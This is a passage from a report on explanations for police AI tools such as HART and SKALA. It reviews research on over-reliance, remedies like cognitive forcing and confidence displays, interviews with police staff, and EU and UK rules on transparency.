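Persuasion of this kind can look like an improvement in the accuracy figures. Suppose an explanation raises the acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by the same share, d. With two possible answers and R right and W wrong recommendations, the formula for correct decisions given earlier implies that

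change in correct decisions = d × (R − W).

If a classifier is right about 80 of 100 cases and an explanation raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice by 5 percentage points, users make 0.05 × (80 − 20) = 3 more correct decisions without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The small benefit in Haag's pooled results could have arisen this way, because accuracy alone doesn't separate persuasion from better judgement.

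The same explanation does harm if most of the recommendations are wrong. Only about 34 in 100 of HART's "high" ratings were correct in the 2013 data. If officers could only accept or reject each "high" rating, the extra persuasion would change the number of correct decisions per 100 ratings by 0.05 × (34 − 66), a loss of 1.6. A force that tested a persuasive display on all its forecasts together could find an average gain and miss the loss among the "high" ratings.

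### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy makes users think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of this, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's. In another they had to click to see the advice, and in the third they had to wait for it. The task was to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal by replacing an ingredient.

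Cognitive forcing reduced the 199 participants' over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. The main comparison combined the three cognitive forcing designs, so it is weaker evidence for any one of them. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A police force that chose software by asking officers which version they liked could therefore reject the most effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, which suggests that the officers most inclined to accept advice without thought might benefit least.

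Later results on cognitive forcing are mostly encouraging. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects, while several other methods had neutral or negative effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared versions of cognitive forcing in AI-assisted writing and found that most differences in over-reliance between them were not statistically significant.

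Using the technique selectively could reduce its drawbacks. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing users to pause when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. A ten-second delay with a message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. The researchers also varied the explanations with the user's trust, giving reasons for or against the advice, and found that the two kinds of explanation had complementary benefits.

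Judging first would take custody officers little time. If writing down a forecast took two minutes, Durham officers would have spent about 740 hours on the 22,265 HART assessments that Fair Trials counted, or roughly 150 hours a year. The force would then have had a continuous record of officers' forecasts, like the one it kept for a few weeks in 2016.

Having officers judge a case before they see the model's output protects against automation bias, because they have to look at the case themselves. But an officer who has committed to an answer may defend it, so judging first could strengthen confirmation bias and raise the under-reliance rate.

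### Explanations that are quick to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that users weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. A simple version of this is that a user will check if

c < p × L,

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and L is what the user loses by accepting wrong advice. For example, an analyst who thinks that one suggested link in five is wrong, and that a wrong link wastes an hour, should be willing to spend up to 12 minutes checking. If checking means comparing two long case files for half an hour, the analyst will probably accept the link. If the display opens the two reports at the sentences about the forced back door, checking may take a minute.

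Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. An explanation that made the AI's answer easy to verify reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but had little effect when people could easily solve the maze themselves. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers suggest that many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task unaided.

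Links to sources may have a similar benefit. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. The police equivalent would be a clickable bar for "intelligence reports" that opens the reports.

The remedy takes little of officers' time and suits tasks where the evidence is in the file. It helps less with forecasts, because an officer can verify that a suspect has three earlier offences, but no document shows whether that suspect will commit a fourth. A path through a maze also proves that the answer is right, whereas two matching sentences in burglary reports are only some evidence of a shared offender, and a third sentence that contradicts them might not be highlighted.

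When an analyst accepts a false link, much of the loss L falls on the person whom detectives then question. An analyst who considers only the wasted time will therefore check less than that person would want.

### Showing how uncertain the classifier is

A confidence display shows the classifier's estimate of its chance of being right. It is useful only if the estimate is calibrated, meaning that the classifier is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. HART's vote counts could have supplied a calibrated estimate if the force had checked them against outcomes.

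Pooled results don't show a clear benefit from displaying an AI's confidence. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average effect of combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without. The difference was not significant. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support and reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people agree with it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Text and visual explanations did not significantly change reliance.

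Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people to trust the model more in cases where it was more reliable, but this was not enough to make their decisions more accurate. They explain that knowing when to trust the model may not lead to better decisions, because a user who sees that the advice is doubtful also needs information the model lacks to improve on it.

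In *In Automation We Trust*, Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020) had people help to train a simulated image classifier by confirming or changing its labels on 25 images. They combined five ways of choosing the images with seven displays, which ranged from no information about confidence to a number, bar charts and scatter plots. People who saw only images that the classifier labelled with high confidence changed fewer labels and trusted it more afterwards. The choice of images appeared to affect trust more than the display did.

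A salesperson who demonstrates a crime-linking tool on easy cases could therefore lead officers to trust it too much, even if the finished product displays confidence figures. Those figures can also be wrong where users most need them, because a classifier may assign high confidence to its predictions about people unlike anyone in its training data.

### Teaching users where the classifier goes wrong

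Designers might also tell users about the classifier's weaknesses. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told some participants how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them. They found that this information could improve the combined accuracy of people and AI, partly by helping people notice the AI's mistakes.

Users can learn the same lesson from experience if they find out whether each decision was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people using AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

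Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments have not tested explanations fairly, because participants had no chance to learn when to believe them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The positive estimate is based on 24 effects, and none of the 74 papers randomly varied whether participants got feedback. Alufaisan's participants got feedback after every case, and explanations still made no detectable difference to how accurately they predicted reoffending.

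Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is accurate and timely, and that noise and delay obstruct learning. This suggests that recorded reoffending is poor feedback on a HART forecast, since a custody officer would wait two years for it and it would still be unreliable. An officer who sorts crime reports could get reliable feedback from a colleague the same day.

When outcomes take a long time to emerge, a force could train officers on old cases instead. These cases should include the classifier's mistakes at roughly their usual rate. If there were too many, officers would learn to distrust good advice, and if there were too few, they would have the same problem as Iuzzolino's participants. The training takes officers away from their regular duties, and the force would have to repeat it whenever the developers changed the model.

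### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes removing the recommendation altogether. He argues that most systems recommend one answer and then justify it, which gives users little reason to consider any other. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the user chooses which hypotheses to examine and the software shows the evidence for and against each one.

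One way to measure such evidence is its weight, the logarithm of how much more often it occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false) ].

Suppose two burglaries both involved a forced back door. If this happens in 60% of pairs by the same offender and 20% of other pairs, the ratio is 3, which supports a link. Suppose also that the goods stolen were of different kinds. If this happens in 30% of same-offender pairs and 60% of others, the ratio is 0.5, which counts against a link. An analyst would see both facts, with bars pointing in opposite directions. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

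A link can still be unlikely when the ratio is above 1. In the earlier example of 86 solved burglaries, the odds that any pair was linked were 43 to 3,612, or 1 to 84. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 raises those odds to just 1 to 56. A display that left out the starting odds could mislead an analyst as badly as HART's "high" label.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the proposal based on weights of evidence in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this version than with a recommendation or an explanation alone, though under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. These early results are promising, but they come from supporters of the proposal.

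Intelligence analysts already use a similar method on paper, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list several explanations and score how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps. Software could enforce the steps and do the arithmetic, but analysts would still choose which hypotheses to examine, and could miss evidence against one suspect if they never considered another.

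### How much the police experiments tell us about these remedies

The experiments with police and intelligence staff described earlier included parts of several remedies, but none isolated the effect of any remedy on decision accuracy.

| Remedy | Main cost | Closest evidence from police or intelligence staff |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Extra time; users like it less | Everyone in the hotspot experiment chose first, so there was no comparison |
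| Explanations that are quick to check | Designers must link each reason to its source | Not tested in those experiments |
| Showing uncertainty | Little time; may cause people to reject good advice | Part of the hotspot explanations, but not shown separately |
| Teaching users about errors | Training time, repeated when the model changes | Descriptions of Pan's limits reduced misunderstanding, with no known answer to score |
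| Evidence for several hypotheses | More to read; slightly more under-reliance | The test of the paper method by Dhami and colleagues |

In the hotspot experiment, some participants accepted the assistant's answer rather than work through a crowded explanation, so putting all the remedies on one screen could add to over-reliance. A force might do better to have officers make their own judgement first, then show them one warning about the specific case and keep the remaining detail behind a link.

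## Interviews, observation and legal duties in police organisations

In most experiments, the person who sees the display also makes the decision, but in a police force a forecast may pass through several people before an officer acts on it. Any of them can change it, ignore it or leave out the explanation. Researchers have interviewed police staff and watched them work to find out what they want from an explanation and what they do with one. The studies are small, and none of those described below measured whether decisions improved.

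### Asking questions about a burglary forecast

When Stoffel worked with the state criminal investigation office of North Rhine-Westphalia, the project team chose a decision tree to forecast burglaries, mainly because analysts could follow it. By 2025, the office's forecasting team, SKALA, was using a random forest and no explanation method. At the start of each week, the team shared new forecasts with analysts in regional police agencies, who evaluated them and sent them on to operational units. Patrol officers were then supposed to spend more time in the risk areas.

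Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, tried out an explanation tool with four of these analysts in three police units. A researcher first sat with the analysts while they worked on the week's forecasts, then interviewed them. A few weeks later, each analyst used the tool for about an hour, with no set task, and was interviewed again. In the tool, they picked a residential quarter on a map and clicked on ready-made questions, such as which features had mattered most to its forecast. The software answered in template sentences, using LIME, counterfactuals and other standard methods.

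The analysts generally liked the tool. Two of them thought the questions about the most and least important features were relevant, but users could not understand the question about which group of features predicted the result with the greatest certainty. Some analysts struggled with the counterfactuals even when they understood the wording. They also wanted information that the tool didn't offer, such as why an area had not become a risk area and when the offences had happened.

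Beer and colleagues trace most of the difficulties to mismatches in language and relevance. The model's features were statistical summaries, such as the number of offences within a certain radius and period, while the analysts thought about motorways, seasons and what residents own. Analysts also distinguished explanations they needed for their work from ones that were merely interesting, and they tended to regard anything "scientific" as SKALA's job.

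Two analysts said they would use the tool selectively, to answer questions they received or to get to know the model better. The other two thought it would help newcomers. None of them is reported as planning to use it to catch wrong forecasts, although that use matters most for appropriate reliance.

### Understanding a substitute

The researchers were not allowed to use SKALA's random forest, so they trained a surrogate on historical data and SKALA's risk labels. Of 120 features, they used the 10 that did best when each was tested on its own. They measured the surrogate's recall (here, the share of SKALA's risk areas that it also flagged) and precision (the share of its flagged areas that SKALA had also flagged). Both varied by region. The counts below restate the researchers' two examples as numbers of areas for every 100 that SKALA flagged.

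| | Recall 0.25, precision 0.63 | Recall 0.51, precision 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| SKALA's risk areas that the surrogate flagged | 25 | 51 |
| SKALA's risk areas that the surrogate missed | 75 | 49 |
| Other areas that the surrogate flagged | 15 | 181 |

Two analysts said the tool had improved their understanding of SKALA's model, particularly of the factors behind its predictions. But the tool explained a substitute for that model, which missed three-quarters of the risk areas in some regions. Analysts generally considered the explanations accurate, although they had no way to check. Interviews alone could not have revealed this problem, because people who wrongly think they understand a model can give the same answers as people who do understand it.

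Beer and colleagues acknowledge that their results on counterfactuals may not hold for the real model. They are more confident about the difficulty with features, because SKALA's model also uses statistical summaries.

### The appeal of a causal story

One analyst said an ideal explanation would be that a residential quarter is unimportant because its residents have too little money for expensive watches, so burglars stay away. This is easy to remember and to pass on to a patrol officer, but it is also a claim about why burglars choose their targets, which no display of the model's features can establish.

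Beer and colleagues suggest that analysts would find a meaningful narrative in their own terms easier to grasp. They are probably right, but a fluent story would also make a wrong forecast more convincing. Baber, McCormick and Apperley wrote *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (2021) for CREST, a British research centre on security threats partly funded by the intelligence agencies. The paper's first guideline is that explanations should include relevant causes. Designers who follow it need to distinguish the causes of an output from the causes of a crime. An analyst can check against the model whether a score rose because there were four burglaries nearby last week, but would need other evidence that burglars are returning to the area because they succeeded there last time.

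### What Dutch and British users asked for

*Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of Dutch police employees who use a text classifier. They cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether they could interpret or understand it. The Netherlands Police partly funded the research.

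This preference makes sense for people with a queue of documents to get through. A user who can read the text can correct the classifier without knowing how it works. But users can value understanding too little. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch study also suggests that people with no prior opinion may misread an explanation and reach a decision that contradicts both the explanation and the classifier's output. Zocholl and colleagues, who work at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, draw on the same study to recommend short explanations in ordinary language with only one numerical measure.

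Beer and colleagues also mention a test in which officers preferred written explanations of a text classifier to charts and numbers. However, the paper they cite is about forecasting crime with regression, so the reference looks wrong. Even if the finding is sound, it shows only what officers preferred, and Beer and colleagues' own study shows that sentences can be as hard to follow as charts when the features are unfamiliar.

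British investigators put more weight on reasons. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed twelve investigators from three teams in one UK agency, in sessions of up to 90 minutes. The agency allowed the researchers to take notes but not to record. Two researchers independently extracted requirements from the notes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was about 0.4 to 0.5 for the first three interviews and 0.62 to 0.86 for the rest. After removing duplicates and anything outside the project's scope, the researchers had 827 requirements.

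Investigators wanted a system that could handle large volumes of data quickly, but one said they would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate. Several asked for a summary report explaining each output. One described this as a statement of the tool's findings, with a few key elements to go back and review. This is close to the quick-to-check explanations in the maze experiments. Another investigator wanted the tool to show when an output was uncertain. The researchers suggest reporting confidence either as a number or in the words that British intelligence analysts already use, which range from "remote chance" to "almost certain".

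The British and Dutch findings differ less than they first appear to. Participants in two of the British interviews named ease of use as the most important quality. The tasks also differed. The British teams deal with distressing criminal material and have to justify what they do with it, so they have more reason to want an explanation of each decision.

Some investigators offered to explain their corrections so that the system could learn from them. This could improve the model, but it may also reduce investigators' trust in it. Nowack and colleagues cite an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) in which people who gave a system feedback trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who gave none, whether or not the system had improved.

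Interviews like these can stop developers from building a display nobody will use, but stated preferences don't show that a display improves judgement. In the cognitive forcing experiment described earlier, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to reduce over-reliance.

### Officers who kept the first map

How people use a tool can differ from what they say about it. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) watched 60 people in Milwaukee use an interactive crime map in the summer of 2019, then interviewed them. The participants were 39 community members, 14 technical experts and 7 law enforcement agents. The map showed hotspots of robbery, larceny or vehicle theft, based on public police data from 2012 to 2017, and participants could change the settings and redraw it.

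The software used kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results:

f(x) = (1 / nh²) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

Here x is a point on the map, xᵢ is the location of crime i, n is the number of crimes, and K is usually a bell-shaped curve. The bandwidth h controls how widely the map spreads each crime, and it can change where the hotspots appear. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, two crimes produce separate peaks only if they are more than 2h apart. If they are 600 metres apart, a bandwidth of 200 metres shows two hotspots, one at each crime, while a bandwidth of 400 metres shows a single hotspot halfway between them, where police recorded no crime. Participants in Milwaukee could choose from four bandwidths, the largest four times the smallest.

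The law enforcement agents often accepted the first map they saw, along with its default settings. Community members and technical experts were more inclined to try other settings. Community members learned from this that hotspots were estimates and depended on the user's choices, and they used their knowledge of the city to interpret them.

Haque and colleagues interpret the agents' behaviour as anchoring bias, a tendency to stick with the first answer one sees. That is a reasonable reading, but seven people are too few to say much about police in general. The agents also paid more attention to district boundaries and to connections between crimes than to the hotspots themselves, so they may have left the settings alone because no adjustment would make the map show what they wanted to know. The study had no correct map against which to test either explanation.

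A what-if control can't help an officer who never uses it. Showing several maps side by side confused analysts in an early version of the Concept Explorer. A designer could instead have the software try other bandwidths in the background and add a short warning to any hotspot that disappears when the bandwidth changes.

### Who has authority to disagree

Whether an officer can act on an explanation depends partly on the organisation. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam. They called the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which the system strengthened control from above, and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague", which left room for professional judgement. In an algorithmic cage, a chart might convince an officer that a forecast was wrong, but the officer might still not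 be allowed to depart from it. A researcher who measured only the officer's final action would then wrongly conclude that the chart had explained nothing.

Some organisations deal with an opaque model by giving someone the job of interpreting it. Beer and colleagues describe research by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva on intelligence officers in the Dutch police who acted as intermediaries between the data scientists and the officers using the forecasts. The intelligence officers eventually replaced the model's predictions with their own. A display of the model's features would then have misled anyone who received their advice, because the advice no longer came from the model.

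The analysts in North Rhine-Westphalia were in a similar position, and the explanation tool created a new difficulty for them. SKALA normally turns incomplete evidence into a simple statement that an area is or isn't at risk, and takes responsibility for that judgement so that the next unit can get on with its work. Sociologists call this uncertainty absorption. An explanation reveals the uncertainty again, so an analyst who learns that an area only just qualified has to decide whether to forward it, remove it or ask SKALA, and may not know which of these is allowed. A force that introduces such a tool therefore needs a rule for what analysts should do when they find a reason for doubt.

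Officers also affect the features long before a model uses them. Donatz-Fest spent nearly 200 hours observing street-level staff of the Netherlands Police to learn how they turn events into data. She found that this work is deeply embedded in daily policing and that officers' personal values shape it. If two officers record similar disturbances differently, a feature chart built on their reports will make the disturbances themselves look different. An analyst who knows how colleagues write their reports may be able to correct for this.

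### Supervisors, courts, suspects and residents

People other than police users may also need an explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) identifies five uses of explanation in public decisions, each with its own users and goal. Its running example is an early intervention system that looks for the k serving officers most at risk of an adverse incident over the next 12 months, where k is the number the department can help. A supervisor and a flagged officer might need different information from this system. The supervisor has to choose between counselling, training and a change of duties. The officer may want to know why they are on the list, which depends partly on k. If the department could help only 20 people, the officer ranked twenty-first would not be flagged, despite having nearly the same score as the twentieth, and a feature bar would not show the effect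 of this cutoff.

CREST made a similar distinction by publishing separate guides from Baber's project for senior managers and system developers. *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns that a model built on data from one period may not stay relevant, which matters to someone deciding whether to renew a system. *AI and System Developers* (2021) recommends evaluating a model with "what if" questions, and gives the example of a refused loan applicant who asks whether lower outgoings would have changed the decision.

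For a custody tool like HART, the differences might look like this.

| Reader | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Custody officer | Should I follow this forecast? | Limits that apply to this suspect, and records to check |
| Supervisor | Are officers using the tool well? | Error rates for each category, and a log of overruled forecasts |
| Court or defence lawyer | Can I rely on this, or challenge it? | The data, tests and software version behind the output |
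| Suspect | Why did you treat me this way? | The main reasons for the decision, and the part the forecast played |
| Resident | Should the police use this here? | The tool's purpose, its data and its results by neighbourhood |

It would be hard to meet these needs with a single display because some conflict. The number of intelligence reports was one of HART's most useful features to explain to an officer, who could open the reports and check them. Showing the suspect the bar for this feature could reveal that somebody had been talking to the police. A court might need even more detail than the officer, provided under rules that protect the informant.

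Courts also need explanations that others can reproduce. eucrim's *Spotlight Europol Report* summarises Europol's view that evidence collected or analysed by AI must withstand scrutiny and respect the right to a fair trial. Zocholl and colleagues show four explanation methods highlighting noticeably different parts of one image, although the model and its output were the same. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask why the prosecution chose one method over the others. If the police kept only a picture of the explanation, without the method and its settings, they might struggle to answer.

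Residents may question the tool itself before they ask about any single output. The community members in Milwaukee objected that the basic purpose of crime mapping did not match the public's interest, while the technical experts pointed out how much freedom developers have in building such a model. The law enforcement agents suggested redesigns that would fit their work. A feature chart does not address the community members' objections, because it explains the model's output and not the purpose of mapping crime.

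Zocholl and colleagues list eleven qualities of a good explanation, which can conflict even for one reader. An explanation should be simple and selective, but also explicit, which they define as including all relevant information. It should also be deterministic, giving the same result when repeated, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP depend on random samples. They also suggest keeping readers engaged by giving them partial explanations to piece together. This might make an analyst think harder, but it is unlikely to suit the Dutch employees who valued usability.

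### Who benefits when the system is wrong

Zocholl and colleagues argue that an explanation matters most to people whom a system wrongly flags. Their example is a remote identification system that leads police to stop someone and check their identity. A wanted person who is stopped already knows why, and someone who isn't stopped won't ask for a reason, whether or not the system should have flagged them. Zocholl and colleagues conclude that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations.

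The conclusion holds if everything else stays the same, but accurate systems can still lead police to stop mostly the wrong people when wanted people are rare. In an invented example, 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 are wanted. The system detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Police would then make about 109 stops, 100 of them mistaken, even though the system classified 99.9% of the people it scanned correctly.

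The argument also covers only the person affected. An officer deciding whether to make a stop doesn't yet know which kind of case it is, and a supervisor has good reason to investigate a wanted person the system missed. If only flagged cases came with explanations, the supervisor would learn nothing from them about the people the system missed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. It places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm Timelex, explains that some police systems are in this class because those that are not transparent enough could hamper the right to a fair trial, the right of defence and the presumption of innocence.

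Three articles concern explanation, and each has a different audience in mind.

- Article 13 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and its known limits.
- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
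- Article 86 gives a person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right.

An explanation under Article 86 has to cover the decision, so a chart of the model's features would not be enough. If a custody officer detained a suspect partly because of a high forecast and partly because of a threat to a witness, an honest explanation would have to mention both. A display that recorded the officer's own reasons beside the forecast would make such an explanation easier to write.

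The Act's list of high-risk police uses covers systems that assess people or evidence, such as those that estimate someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim. It doesn't name forecasts of places, so SKALA's burglary forecasts may fall outside these articles. The list would cover a European tool like HART, unless the tool fell under the Act's separate ban on predicting crime from profiling alone.

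The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

According to Zocholl and colleagues, a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice (case C-634/21) means that the law treats an AI system's suggestion as an automated decision when the human input is minimal. The case was about credit scores, and a separate EU directive governs most police data, so the ruling's effect on policing is less certain than they imply. It still gives forces a reason to record how often officers overrule a system, because if officers never do, a lawyer could argue that the system is making the decisions.

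### The UK's transparency standard

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main instrument for publishing information about public-sector algorithms is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template launched in November 2021 that has a short description for general readers followed by technical detail. The official record for the domestic abuse tool DARAT, mentioned earlier, was produced under this standard. In 2024, the government said it would make the standard compulsory for central departments, which don't include police forces. Police chiefs have endorsed their own covenant, published in 2023, which commits forces to several principles, including that their AI should be transparent and explainable.

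In February and March 2022, when the standard was still a voluntary pilot, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from companies or consultancies for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (2023). Most saw some benefit in taking part in the pilot. They thought it could build public confidence, help forces learn from one another and make developers consider possible harms. Forces need a way to share what they learn, because they have often abandoned tools soon after trying them, usually without giving a formal reason.

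The interviewees disagreed about most practical questions. Some wanted to publish as much as possible, while one police interviewee thought the template already gave more detail than the public could handle. Some would publish early to get comments before spending much money, but others feared that half-finished experiments would alarm people. One interviewee from a company warned that criminals could exploit a published model of which crimes are solvable by being careful about the few pieces of evidence it used, but saw little danger of this with domestic abuse. The interviewees also disagreed about whether publication would lead to more freedom of information requests, and whether that would matter.

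A police interviewee worried about publishing accuracy figures because "60% doesn't sound very good at all". HART's accuracy figures would have raised the same worry. An accuracy figure means little without a comparison, so an honest record would also give the accuracy of custody officers and of someone who gave the same answer every time. Zilka and colleagues recommended more guidance on how forces should describe and justify accuracy rates.

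Because everyone volunteered, the sample probably leaned towards people who favour openness, and it may not reflect the views of chief officers. Zilka and colleagues also stress that they interviewed people who might write the records, not those who would read them. Citizens in the Dutch experiments trusted police recommendations more after any kind of explanation, so a force could gain public confidence from a record that few readers understood.

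### Complying without helping anyone decide

Rules can ensure that developers provide explanations without making those explanations useful. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers received policies on explanation and had to design explanations for end users of an image classifier. Of these developers, 98% marked the parts of the image that had influenced the output, mostly with ready-made software: 63% used a method called anchors, 19% LIME and 8% SHAP. Many didn't tell the user how to read the result. To explain the model as a whole, more than half gave technical statistics and descriptions of the training data, and only about half stated what the model was for.

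The developers were not working for the police, but a supplier preparing for Article 13 would have the same software and would also be tempted to use it, because a bar chart is easy to generate and lets the supplier show an inspector that an explanation exists. The British investigators who asked for reasons, and the German analysts who couldn't relate the features to their work, would need explanations that take longer to make.

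Full compliance with these duties would not show that officers judge better. None of the three articles requires anyone to compare officers' decisions with and without the explanation, and the UK template calls for a description of the tool, not an experiment on its users. A force could meet every duty while its officers continued to follow wrong forecasts. The records it keeps for legal reasons could help detect this if they include each officer's own judgement, the forecast, the final decision and what happened next.
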